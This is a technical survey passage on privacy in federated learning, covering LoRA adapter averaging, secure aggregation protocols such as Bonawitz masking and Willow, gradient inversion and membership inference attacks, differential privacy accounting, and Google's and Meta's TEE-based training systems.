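The error disappears if all clients have the same $A$ or the same $B$, and it tends to grow as their adapters drift apart. Adapters drift further when clients have very different data, and *CFLoRA* (2026) notes that the error also compounds from round to round. *ILoRA* (2025) reports that FedIT's performance fell by 19% when the clients' data became more uneven. Some of that drop probably occurs because clients with different data pull the model in different directions, which happens even when the averaging is exact. One way to avoid the averaging error is to train only one of the two matrices at a time. *Align Before Aggregation* (2026) describes LoRA-A², which alternates between them.

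Clients with different hardware may also need adapters of different sizes. A large hospital might train an adapter with $r=32$ while a small clinic can manage only $r=8$, and the server can't average matrices of different shapes. The simplest solution is to pad the smaller matrices with zeros. But if only one of ten equal clients has the larger adapter, averaging shrinks the extra entries in both of its matrices to a tenth of their value, and their product to a hundredth. *Preventing Rank Collapse in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation with Client Heterogeneity* (2026) traces the loss of this extra capacity to averaging over all clients when only some of them train the extra entries.

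Researchers have proposed several alternatives:

- **Stacking.** The server places the clients' matrices next to each other, so that their product is exactly the sum of the individual changes. Ten adapters with $r=8$ then become one with $r=80$, which is more for every client to download.
- **Decomposition.** The server multiplies out each client's adapter, averages the full-size results and computes the best approximation for each client's size. *SeFoRA* (2026) describes this approach, which means more work for the server. *RBLA+* (2026) tries to extract adapters of the right size at a lower cost.
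- **Nesting.** In *PreLort* (2026), clients train their adapters so that the first few dimensions are useful on their own. The server then averages each part only over the clients that have it.

None of these has become the clear standard. *Align Before Aggregation* argues that methods for adapters of different sizes don't ensure that the same position in two clients' adapters has the same meaning, so the server may be averaging unrelated values.

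### Masks that cancel

To compute the weighted average, the server needs only the total amount of data across clients and the sum of their updates, each multiplied by that client's amount of data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol that reveals these totals without revealing any client's own values.

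Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. All calculations are modulo a fixed number, 100 in this example, so only the remainder after division by 100 counts. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 17, clients 1 and 3 share 40, and clients 2 and 3 share 8.

| Client | Update | Calculation | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
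| 1 | 5 | 5 + 17 + 40 = 62 | 62 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 − 17 + 8 = −7 | 93 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 − 40 − 8 = −44 | 56 |

The server adds 62, 93 and 56 to get 211, which is 11 modulo 100, the sum of the updates 5, 2 and 4. It can't learn anything about client 1's update from 62 alone, because the masks are random and every update from 0 to 99 is equally likely to have produced that value.

Updates contain fractions, so clients first scale and round them to whole numbers. They also use a modulus larger than any possible sum. An update with a million numbers needs a million masks for each pair of clients. That is too many to exchange, so each pair agrees on a short secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, and both clients generate the same masks from it. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that with 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit numbers per client, each client would send 1.73 times as much data as without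 protection.

### Clients that drop out

Suppose client 3's battery dies before it sends anything. The server has 62 and 93, which add up to 55 modulo 100, but the correct sum is 7. The extra 48 comes from the two masks that client 3's message would have cancelled.

To prepare for dropouts, each client splits its secret into shares and distributes them among the other clients before anyone sends an update. A threshold number of shares is enough to reconstruct a secret, and fewer reveal nothing about it. When client 3 disappears, the others send the server their shares of its secret. The server uses them to reconstruct the masks 40 and 8, subtracts them and gets 7.

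Reconstructing the masks can expose client 3's update if client 3 was only slow. Its value of 56 arrives after the reconstruction, and the server can add 48 to get 104, or 4 modulo 100, which is the update. Each client therefore adds a second mask that no other client knows, and distributes shares of that mask too. The server may ask for the pairwise masks of a client that dropped out or the second mask of a client that finished, but honest clients never provide both for the same client.

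A dishonest server could tell half the clients that client 3 had dropped out and the other half that it had finished. If the threshold is high, neither half has enough shares to meet it. Bonawitz and colleagues set the threshold above half of the clients if the server follows the rules, at two thirds if it may lie about who dropped out, and at four fifths if it can also read some clients' memory. However, a high threshold makes the round fail if too few clients finish.

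The protocol is most vulnerable at the start, when phones exchange keys. They usually can't contact one another directly, so the keys pass through the server, which could substitute its own keys. Bonawitz and colleagues consider this risk tolerable because the code for this stage is short enough to audit or could run in a TEE. An attacker who takes over the server after the key exchange can't exploit this weakness.

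Secure aggregation also limits the choice of adapter method. It allows averaging $A$ and $B$, which needs only sums, but rules out stacking, which requires the server to see each client's matrices. Clients could multiply out their adapters and submit the full-size product for exact averaging, but would lose the small uploads that adapters allow.

### Willow and clients that send one message

In the masking protocol, clients have to wait for one another. In *Willow*, Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024) note that if ten phones connect per second, gathering 10,000 takes more than 15 minutes, and by then some of the first may have disconnected. Their protocol lets each phone send a single message whenever it is ready.

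A small committee, which can consist of ordinary devices, creates a public key in advance. Each client encrypts its update with a fresh key, then encrypts that key with the committee's public key. In a simplified example, three clients have updates of 5, 2 and 4 and keys of 30, 81 and 15. They send 35, 83 and 19, which the server adds up to get 37 modulo 100. The server also adds up the encrypted keys, and the committee decrypts only their total, 126, or 26 modulo 100. The server subtracts 26 from 37 to get 11, the sum of the updates, without seeing any individual key.

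The committee's decryption work doesn't depend on the length of the updates. If the server might be malicious, a second group, which can overlap with the first, checks that the server has counted no client twice and isn't requesting the key of just one client. The method relies on an honest majority in each group. The server needs about 407 milliseconds of computation per client, compared with 2.5 for an earlier protocol, Flamingo. Bell-Clark and colleagues estimate that the computation for a million clients would still cost less than 50 cents, at 0.4 US cents per processor-hour. The server can process clients in parallel to shorten the wait.

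The checking work grows with the number of clients, which becomes a burden at very large scale. In *WillowFold*, Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) reduce it to verifying one proof of under 60 KB, which takes less than a second for 8 million clients. They also found a gap in Willow's security proof. A dishonest client could try to build its encrypted key from other clients' keys so that all but one cancel out. Ruling this out requires a stronger kind of proof from each client than the original analysis assumed.

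Google used both the masking protocol and Willow in its earlier federated system, according to Daly and colleagues. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) explain that secure aggregation had seen limited use because devices had to stay online for several rounds. Google now combines a one-message protocol with TEEs, so that breaking a TEE alone doesn't expose anyone's data. The first announced use of this system is collecting statistics on how well Android's safety features work, a simpler task than training a model.

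### What the sum still reveals

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but the server learns their sum in every round and has the final model. Both the sums and the model can contain traces of individual people's data. The sum also hides less when fewer clients contribute. If two hospitals train together and both see the sum, each can subtract its own update and obtain the other's exactly.

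The protocol doesn't guarantee that the server uses the sum honestly, either. The server could leave out some clients or alter the model before sending it back. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) has clients attach signatures that can be added together like the updates. Clients can then detect a false sum by checking the published total against the combined signature, but they can't tell whether the server chose the participants for its own purposes.

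### A server that chooses or invents its clients

If the server's operator controls clients 1 and 2 in the example, it knows that their updates are 5 and 2, and it can subtract them from the total of 11 to learn that client 3's update is 4. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) describes attacks of this kind, in which a server follows the training protocol but manipulates which clients take part. The operator can add clients it controls without recruiting real users, by running software that pretends to be thousands of phones.

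Even a small fraction of dishonest clients can be enough to defeat secure aggregation. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) considers a population of 100,000 clients, of which 1% are dishonest. Those 1,000 clients could fill a whole round, which typically has only a few hundred participants. The paper also shows how accomplices can help the server defeat secret sharing. Suppose a round has 100 participants, 34 of them accomplices, and recovering a secret takes 67 shares. The server can divide the 66 honest clients into two groups of 33, then tell one group that a victim dropped out and the other that it did not. Each group's shares, combined with those of the accomplices, reach 67, so the server obtains both of the victim's secrets.

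Fewer accomplices can still weaken differential privacy if every client is supposed to add part of the random noise. Jiang and colleagues ran a test with 70 participants per round, 40% of whom secretly added no noise. After 50 rounds, the privacy loss (ε) was 11.8 instead of the planned 6.

One remedy takes the choice of participants away from the server. Each client uses its secret key to compute a random number for the round and a proof that it computed the number correctly. The number determines whether the client takes part, and the other participants check the proof. Dishonest clients then make up about the same proportion of participants as of the whole population, and rounds take less than 10% longer. The server may still exclude a small fraction of slow or otherwise unsuitable clients before the draw. The method works well only if it's hard to register fake clients, because an operator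 who can add a million of them will win most of the draws.

Bell-Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a server can invent clients if nobody can verify identities. They suggest adding noise to the sum so that it reveals little about an honest client even when all the others are fake. The noise must come from a group with an honest majority, such as Willow's committee, whose members would then have to send as much data as an update contains.

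Takagi and Hasegawa instead let a TEE on the server add the noise, so fake clients can't reduce it by withholding their share. The client auditors described earlier also keep the server from repeating a round with a more convenient set of clients. This approach again relies on trusted hardware, but the hardware runs a much smaller program than a full training job. For a few hospitals that know one another, ordinary contracts and identity checks are probably a simpler defence against fake clients. Phone users have no such way to check who else is in the round.

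## What model updates reveal, and differential privacy

Others can sometimes reconstruct a client's raw data from its update, and traces of individual examples can remain in the sum of many updates and in the finished model. Differential privacy limits how strong those traces can be.

### How a gradient can contain its input

A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. The backward pass works out the error $e_j$, the rate at which the loss changes with the layer's output $j$. The gradients are then

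$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ji}} = e_j\, x_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_j} = e_j$$

so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns the input. Suppose the input is (3, 5) and the error is 0.2. The weight gradient is (0.6, 1.0), the bias gradient is 0.2, and the division gives (3, 5) again. If this is the model's first layer, those two numbers are the client's data, for example the brightness of two pixels.

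The division recovers an input exactly only if a single example activates the neuron, as Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*. Suppose the batch also contains the input (9, 2) with an error of 0.1. The summed gradients are then (1.5, 1.2) for the weights and 0.3 for the bias. Dividing the first by the second gives (5, 4), a weighted average of the two inputs that matches neither.

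Language models also leak words more directly. A model stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and in many models only the rows for tokens in the training text receive a gradient. The update therefore shows which words a client used, but not their order. In one test in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026), checking which rows had gradients identified 866 of 921 tokens with no false positives.

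### From guessing images to altering the model

Deeper networks rarely allow a simple division. In 2019, Zhu, Liu and Han introduced a more general attack in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. The attacker starts with random data $x$ and labels $y$, computes the gradient they would produce, and keeps adjusting them to solve

$$\min_{x,\,y}\; d\big(\nabla L(x, y),\; g\big)$$

where $g$ is the gradient the client sent and $d$ measures the distance between the two. If the gradients match closely enough, the guess may resemble the client's data. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) reports that early versions worked poorly on batches of more than eight images, and that a later one reached 48.

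Text is harder to reconstruct this way because there is no word halfway between "cat" and "dog". *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how researchers adapted the attack. TAG changed the matching for language models, and LAMP added a second language model to steer the guesses towards natural sentences. DAGER, from 2024, instead tests every token in the vocabulary and keeps those that fit the geometry of the gradient. The test stops working once the number of tokens in the batch reaches roughly the model's width, because then every token fits.

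For a LoRA adapter, that limit is the rank $r$, usually between 1 and 64, so an honest-but-curious server could use DAGER only on a very short text. But a malicious server can alter the model to make the client's gradients more revealing. In the Robbing the Fed attack, the server inserts a layer whose neurons all measure the same property, such as brightness, with different cutoffs. If exactly one image falls between two neighbouring cutoffs, the gradients of the two neurons differ only by that image's contribution, so the server subtracts one from the other and divides as above. Guo and colleagues also describe LOKI, an attack in which the server sends each client a differently altered model so that it can separate their data even under secure aggregation.

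*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) extends this approach to adapters. The server poisons both the frozen base model and the adapter, so that the gradient for each column of the adapter's matrix $B$ comes mostly from the token at one position. This exposes up to $r$ tokens per layer, and the server combines several layers to recover longer texts.

Clients could look for such tampering. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical check of the weights before training starts, and argues that such checks keep these attacks from seriously threatening practical systems. Sami and colleagues object that users often download models without checking them, and that phones train unattended at night. A check also helps only if the client's software is trustworthy, and on a phone the same company often supplies both the app and the server.

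### How realistic are the attacks?

Researchers have disagreed for years about how serious a threat gradient inversion attacks pose. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that some attacks relied on strong assumptions and became much weaker without them. By contrast, *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) argues that the field has underestimated the threat to language models. Much of the disagreement comes from testing different kinds of data.

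There is strong evidence that images are hard to reconstruct from a model update once a client has taken several local training steps. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) scored reconstructions by how different they look from the original, and treated anything above 0.1 as unrecognizable. With eight small images, the score was 0.005 after one local step, 0.117 after four and 0.227 after eight. Clients in federated averaging may take hundreds of steps before sending an update.

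*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* tested five modern image models under conditions that favoured the attacker, with one image per batch and known labels. The attack recovered a partly recognizable picture from only one model, Swin-T. Small design choices, such as the order of operations inside a ResNet-18, could decide whether the attack worked. The tests did not cover malicious servers or attackers who already have a generator trained on similar images.

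Text has proved more vulnerable. The attack in *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) first assembles candidate sentences from tokens that fit the gradient, then looks for the small set of sentences whose gradients best add up to the observed one. Li and Li measured success with ROUGE-L, which scores how much of the original text appears in the right order. The attack recovered meaningful text even from batches of 128.

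Shrikanth and colleagues show that the attacker can be a client rather than the server. Every client receives the model before and after a round, so it can calculate the average gradient and subtract its own contribution. Their program then proposes sentences and accepts one only if its gradient appears in the remainder at a consistent strength. It subtracts the gradients of accepted sentences and searches again. In the main test, the first pass found 51 of 128 sentences, and searching again after subtraction found another 49. Secure aggregation would not prevent this, because the attack needs only the average.

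| Study | Training data | Examples in the gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Images of 32 × 32 pixels | 8 | Clear copies after one local step, unrecognizable after eight |
| *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* | Images of 224 × 224 pixels | 1 | Partly recognizable for one of five models |
| Li and Li | Long film reviews, GPT-J-6B | 4 | ROUGE-L of 89 |
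| Li and Li | Long film reviews, GPT-J-6B | 16 | ROUGE-L of 76 |
| Shrikanth and colleagues | Film review sentences of up to 16 tokens, Pythia-160M | 128, from four clients | 78% recovered exactly |
| Shrikanth and colleagues | Film review sentences of up to 8 tokens, Pythia-160M | 512 | 41 to 43% recovered exactly |

The scores for text are not directly comparable, because a reconstruction can have a high ROUGE-L score without reproducing any sentence exactly. Li and Li's method recovered no sentence exactly when Shrikanth and colleagues ran it in their own setting.

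Extra local steps also seem to protect text less than images. Li and Li still recovered a lot of text after several local passes over the data, and Shrikanth and colleagues got the same recovery rate in all 20 combinations of step count and learning rate they tried. Guo and colleagues' advice to use larger batches and more local steps comes from image experiments, so a hospital that trains on doctors' notes shouldn't rely on it.

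The text attacks also have limits. Shrikanth and colleagues' full method works only on models whose layers run their two main parts in parallel, and a reduced version for other models is less precise. With 32 emails in the sum, the attack recovered every text of up to 48 tokens but far fewer at 96. Recovery approaches zero as the number of tokens grows relative to the model's width. A round of 6,500 phones with 16 tokens each would have 135 times as many tokens as the width of Pythia-160M, far more than the attack could handle. The risk looks greatest when a few institutions fine-tune all the weights of a language model on short texts.

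Uncertainty about these attacks can end a project. In a pilot, two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the local models might contain sensitive information that another participant could extract, and the providers did not extend the pilot. According to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, the regulatory stance in Sweden has since become more favourable towards projects that assess the specific risks.

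Informal defences are hard to assess because a better attack may defeat them. Du and colleagues found that rounding or compressing gradients stopped the attacks they tested. But Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) had already shown in *Learning to Invert* that an attacker can train a model on other data to recover private training data from gradients despite such defences.

### What the finished model reveals

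Even if nobody can read the updates, an attacker can query the finished model. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. A simple version measures the model's loss on the record, since models usually have a lower loss on examples they trained on than on similar ones that weren't in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, showing that somebody's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

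A language model can also repeat text it has memorized. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to DP-fy Your Data* that a model used to generate synthetic data can likewise produce near-copies of real records. Secure aggregation can't prevent membership inference or memorization, because it produces the same sum of updates, and therefore the same model, as training without it.

### A bound for one person's data

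Differential privacy (DP) requires the result of training to be almost as likely without any one person's data as with it. Formally, a training procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in R] + \delta$$

for every set of results $R$ and every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that the guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

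The protection each person gets depends on how much data $D$ and $D'$ differ by. If they differ by a single sentence, somebody who typed the same secret in 500 sentences gets much weaker protection. Phone systems therefore usually protect everything a user contributes. For a group of hospitals, the natural unit is the patient, because hiding an entire hospital among ten would require too much noise. DP also doesn't hide what many people have in common, so a model may still learn a code name that thousands of employees type.

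The usual recipe for federated learning has four steps:

1. Each client measures the length of its update and shrinks the update if it exceeds a limit $C$. With $C = 1$, the update (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
2. The server sums the updates and adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every number. The factor $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.
3. The server divides by the number of clients and changes the model.
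4. The operator counts how often each client can have taken part and calculates the total privacy loss.

Clipping limits how much one person can change the sum, but it hides nothing by itself. If the client in the first example halves its update, the gradients become (0.3, 0.5) and 0.1, and dividing the first by the second still gives (3, 5). In experiments by Shrikanth and colleagues, clipping left the number of sentences their attack recovered at 100 of 128, while every level of noise they tried reduced it to zero. They didn't calculate a formal privacy guarantee for that noise.

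The noise becomes tolerable when many phones take part. Daly and colleagues report a noise multiplier of 7.38 for an English keyboard model trained on Google's older system, with 6,500 phones per round. After averaging, the noise on each weight was about 0.1% of the clipping limit. With ten phones, it would have been 74%. Large models make this harder because every weight gets its own noise. With ten million weights and 6,500 phones, the noise vector would be about 3.6 times as long as the longest possible average update. Training still works because the noise partly averages out over many rounds, while the useful part of the updates stays similar from round to round and adds up.

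### Adding up the privacy loss

Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) measures the loss with a single number, $\rho$. With fresh, independent Gaussian noise in every round, each participation costs $1/(2\sigma^2)$, and the costs add up. Somebody who takes part three times at $\sigma = 5$ has a total loss of $3/50 = 0.06$. To convert $\rho$ into the more familiar measure, choose $\delta$ and calculate

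$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

Daly and colleagues set a target of $\rho = 0.232$ for one keyboard model. With $\delta = 10^{-10}$, this gives $\varepsilon \approx 4.85$, so one person's data could make some results about 128 times as likely, though such results are very rare. With Gaussian noise at this level, an attacker who starts with even odds and knows everybody else's data could correctly guess whether a person's data was included at most 63% of the time.

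### Who adds the noise

**Central DP** adds the noise once, to the sum. It gives the best accuracy, but the clients have to trust whoever sees the sum before the noise goes in.

**Local DP** needs no such trust, because each client adds enough noise to protect itself before sending anything. But if 6,500 clients each add the noise that would have been enough for the whole sum, the total noise is $\sqrt{6500} \approx 81$ times as large.

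In **distributed DP**, each of $n$ clients adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma C/\sqrt{n}$, so the sum contains the same amount of noise as under central DP. A single update has too little noise to be safe, so this method needs secure aggregation. It also relies on clients to add their share honestly.

### Why correlated noise works better

Each new model is the starting model plus all the updates so far, so the noise in the updates accumulates too. DP-FTRL, a family of training methods that Google uses for its keyboard, reduces this buildup by adding noise in later rounds that cancels part of the earlier noise.

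Suppose training lasts two rounds and each person takes part once. With independent noise of variance 1 per round, the final model contains noise of variance 2. Correlated noise subtracts half of the first round's noise in the second round. An observer can use the second result to learn a little about the first round's noise, so each fresh draw needs a variance of 1.25 to give the same privacy. The final variance is

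$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 \times 1.25 + 1.25 \approx 1.56$$

which is 22% less than with independent noise. The advantage grows with the number of rounds. After 1,000 rounds, independent noise has a standard deviation of 31.6, while a standard correlated pattern brings it down to about 3.3. Matrix factorization is the mathematics for finding a good pattern: it splits the matrix that turns separate updates into running totals into two parts, which determine how to reuse the noise.

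Independent noise can make up some of the difference if each round's participants are a secret random sample, because an observer then can't tell which rounds might contain a person's data. Such sampling is difficult with phones, which join when they happen to be charging and on wi-fi. DP-FTRL gives its guarantee without secret sampling.

Correlated noise protects a person less if they participate again soon, because later rounds cancel some of the noise that protected their earlier update. The privacy calculation therefore depends on two limits. Minimum separation is the smallest number of rounds between one person's successive participations, and maximum participation is the largest number of rounds that any one person joins.

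Google's older system let each phone contribute at most once every 144 hours. Over 5,000 rounds, each phone contributed at most 8 times, at least 561 rounds apart. The newer system collects the data first, so it can plan the order in which to use it. With 11.8 million uploads and 6,500 used per round, it can train for about 1,800 rounds before it has to reuse anyone's data. The maximum number of contributions fell to 3 and the minimum separation rose to 1,822 rounds, so the noise multiplier needed for $\rho = 0.232$ fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

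### The cost in accuracy

Small keyboard models can use differential privacy with only a modest loss of performance. In a live test by Daly and colleagues, a model with a third of the previous model's privacy loss left typing speed essentially unchanged. Both models used differential privacy, so the test doesn't show how much accuracy the keyboard would gain without it.

The loss of ability is much clearer in general-purpose language models. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch with DP at $\varepsilon \le 2$. Google said its abilities were similar to those of models trained without DP about five years earlier. When Google gave the model 50 tokens from training documents, it found no detectable memorization of the text that followed. But the guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a person whose writing fills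 many sequences has weaker protection than $\varepsilon \le 2$ suggests.

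## Federated learning inside trusted servers

Differential privacy protects people only if someone actually adds the noise. In Google's earlier keyboard system, Google's server added it, and users had to trust that it did. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) count more than thirty keyboard models that Google launched with differential privacy guarantees that assume an honest server. Google's newest system runs the training program inside TEEs, where outsiders can check what it does.

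Running federated learning inside trusted servers reverses the original idea, in which phones kept their training data and sent model updates. Phones now encrypt the data and upload it.

### From the phone to the finished model

Daly and colleagues describe the system, which Google already uses in production for its Android keyboard. Each upload carries an access policy, a file that lists the software allowed to process it. Google signs the policy and the key service's software and enters both in a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but exposes any attempt to change or remove old ones. The job then runs as follows:

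1. A phone that is charging and on wi-fi selects the data that the task asks for.
2. It downloads the access policy, the key service's public key and the attestation report for that service. It checks the chip's signature, confirms that the key belongs to the attested software, and confirms that the log contains both the software and the policy.
3. It encrypts its data with a fresh key, encrypts that key for the key service, and uploads everything to ordinary storage. The encryption ties the data to the policy, so nobody can swap in a laxer one later.
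4. Days later, the operator starts a root TEE to run the training program. The key service releases the decryption keys only if the root TEE's software and program match the policy.
5. The root TEE checks the attestation of a group of worker TEEs and divides each round's work among them. The program limits each contribution, adds noise to the sum and changes the model.
6. The root TEE releases the anonymized model. The key service records the release, so the operator can't restart the program to get the same result with fresh noise.

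The phone only has to check the key service, because the key service checks the root TEE and the root TEE checks the workers. The phone can therefore disconnect long before the training servers start. It also does much less work, since it no longer trains anything.

### What outsiders can check

The access policy contains the complete Python training program and fingerprints of the software it runs on, including the firmware, kernel and operating system. Publishing the policy therefore makes the program public. In an example from Daly and colleagues, the program stops with an error if the privacy loss would exceed a zCDP of 0.58. Anyone reading the log can look for such a limit, see how the program adds noise, and rebuild the underlying software from its source code to confirm the fingerprints.

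The log also makes it hard to single out one user. Without it, Google could send most phones a strict policy and one target a weak one. Phones reject any policy that isn't in the log, so the weak policy would have to be public. *Confidential Federated Computations* explains that an independent non-profit runs the log. In a simpler version of the design, each phone kept its own record of the policies it had accepted, and an auditor would have needed to inspect every phone to be sure of finding them all.

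Google can still keep parts of a job secret, such as the design of the model, by loading them when the program starts. The privacy guarantee still holds if the secret code processes one user's data at a time and keeps no data from one user to the next, which the published part of the program has to enforce. Code with access to a whole batch could replace the data of 6,500 people with 6,500 copies of one person's data. The noise is only large enough to hide one contribution, so it would do almost nothing to hide that person's data.

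Fake phones are less of a threat here than in secure aggregation. The operator can still invent uploads, but the TEE adds all the noise itself, and the amount doesn't depend on how many participants are real. However, the program must add such noise to everything it releases. Cheu and colleagues give an example from Google's related system for usage statistics, which can automatically set a clipping limit at the 83rd percentile of the data. If an operator mixes Alice's upload with 82 fake ones that have the value 1 and 17 that have the value 2, the 83rd percentile is exactly Alice's value. Google's program adds noise to the percentile too, but an auditor would have to know to check that it does.

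The phone accepts any policy that Google has signed and logged, even a bad one, so outsiders might discover a badly written program only after millions of phones have uploaded their data. *Confidential Federated Computations* suggests that phones could also require a signature from an independent auditor, but the production system did not require one when Google updated the paper in March 2025. Adding this requirement would be a clear improvement, because a public log protects users only if someone reads it.

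Users also depend on the software that performs these checks on the phone, which is now harder to verify than the server. Google has published the source code, but the code runs inside apps that may be proprietary, and outsiders can't always rebuild those apps to confirm what they contain.

### Results for the keyboard

| | Earlier system | TEE-based system |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors to the Japanese model | 8.5 million phones | 17.8 million uploads |
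| Noise multiplier for the English model, at a zCDP of 0.232 and 5,000 rounds | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| zCDP of the English model in the live test | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| The same loss as ε, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Training time for the English model in the live test | 2 months | 3 weeks |

For the Japanese model, the earlier system had reached 24% of the available phones. The new system collected its 17.8 million uploads in about six days, more than twice the number of phones that had contributed before. Phones rarely failed to finish because preparing an upload takes so little work. Most of the available phones that sent nothing had no suitable data. Training took 3,000 rounds with 6,500 uploads each, or 19.5 million contributions, so the program could use most uploads once and the rest twice, whereas the old system favoured phones that were often available. The new system still missed everyone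 whose phone didn't upload during those six days.

Daly and colleagues think that spacing each person's contributions further apart helps more than the drop in noise for the English model suggests, because wider spacing also allows a more efficient pattern of correlated noise.

The live test had 3.5 million phones in each group. The new model had a third of the production model's zCDP, and typing speed and the rate at which people corrected suggestions stayed about the same. ε fell by less than half, from 8.3 to 4.7, because the conversion from zCDP to ε contains a square root. One phone's data can make some results about 4,100 times as likely at the higher ε, but only about 106 times as likely at the lower one.

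These figures come from the best of the groups that used the new system, and Daly and colleagues describe the typing metrics as neutral without giving numbers. Google has reported privacy losses below 0.215 before. The 2024 paper gives a zCDP range of 0.0144 to 1.86 for the company's earlier keyboard models. By 2026, unlike before, outsiders could check the privacy guarantee.

### What the new system does not yet do

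One reason for moving training off phones was to allow larger models. Phones and their network connections had limited federated learning to models with about 10 to 20 million parameters. The largest model Google has trained in the new system has only 10 million, so Google has not yet achieved this benefit. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models will need GPUs in the worker TEEs and faster communication between workers and the root. Google's system for usage statistics already runs a language model with 4 billion parameters inside TEEs without GPUs, but only to classify text, which takes far less computation than training.

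The operator can also see which uploads each round uses, though not what they contain. If the sampling were random and hidden from the operator, the same amount of noise would give a stronger privacy guarantee. The program could hide its choices by shuffling the uploads first, or by requesting more than it needs and ignoring some.

A more serious problem is that the system relies on the hardware protections of AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, and researchers have broken both. *Confidential Federated Computations* excludes physical attacks and side channels from its threat model. It argues that privacy holds as long as either the hardware works as intended or nobody has compromised the rest of the platform. An outside attacker would therefore have to defeat both, but a dishonest operator already controls the rest of the platform and would only have to defeat the hardware.

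A breach would also do more damage than before. An intruder on the old server would have found masked updates, and even an unmasked update takes work to turn back into text. In the new system, anyone who obtains the keys can directly read the training data in every upload whose key has not yet expired. Google's researchers suggest combining TEEs with secure multi-party computation, so that compromising a chip would not by itself expose the data. Google already does something similar for some Android safety statistics, but not for keyboard training.

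### Papaya and the smaller enclave

Other designs use a TEE on the server but leave the raw data on the phone. In 2019, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* described how to divide the work between devices, TEEs and ordinary servers as an open question. It mentioned putting only the aggregation in a TEE as one option.

Meta chose this option in *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021). Each phone trains on its own data and hides its update by adding a random mask generated from a 16-byte seed. It sends the masked update to an ordinary server and the encrypted seed to a TEE based on Intel SGX. The server adds up the masked updates. Once enough phones have contributed, the TEE regenerates the masks from the seeds and sends their total to the server, which subtracts it to get the sum of the updates. The arithmetic is the same as in Willow, with a TEE in place of the committee.

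Sending only seeds to the TEE keeps it from becoming a bottleneck. Huba and colleagues estimate that moving 1,000 updates of 20 MB each into the TEE would take about 6.5 seconds; 1,000 seeds total only 16 KB.

Phones don't have to wait for one another, so Papaya can train without fixed rounds. The server changes the model whenever a set number of updates has arrived, for example 100. An update from a phone that started with an older model receives the weight

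$$w = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s}}$$

where $s$ is the number of versions by which the phone's model is out of date. An update that is three versions behind counts half as much as a current one. In tests on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones, this method reached the target accuracy up to five times faster than training in rounds, with about an eighth of the communication.

Papaya's method was also fairer to people who type a lot. Systems that train in rounds often recruit 30% more phones than they need and drop the slowest, which tend to have the most data. For users with the most data, dropping the slowest phones raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 47.8 to 73.2. With Papaya's method, it was 38.5.

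Papaya exposes less than Google's system if its TEE fails, because an attacker would obtain individual updates rather than the text itself. But it offered weaker protection when everything worked, because Huba and colleagues left differential privacy for future work. They describe a public log for the TEE's code, much like Google's. *Confidential Federated Computations* nevertheless says that Papaya lacks external verifiability, perhaps because Huba and colleagues present the log as a design rather than a service outsiders could use.

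For statistics, Meta has since moved closer to Google's approach. In *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), devices send encrypted data to a TEE after checking its attestation. The paper recommends keeping the code inside as simple as possible so that people can audit it. An enclave that adds up masks is far easier to audit than one that runs a full training program.

### Phones that audit the server

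Takagi and Hasegawa also keep training on the phones, but their TEE adds noise that is correlated across rounds, so it needs a reliable record of earlier rounds. If the TEE saves its state to disk, it is vulnerable to rollback. If it saves nothing, a crash ends the run, and a dishonest operator can fake a crash while secretly continuing with fake phones. Google keeps this record in its key service, whereas Takagi and Hasegawa keep it on the phones.

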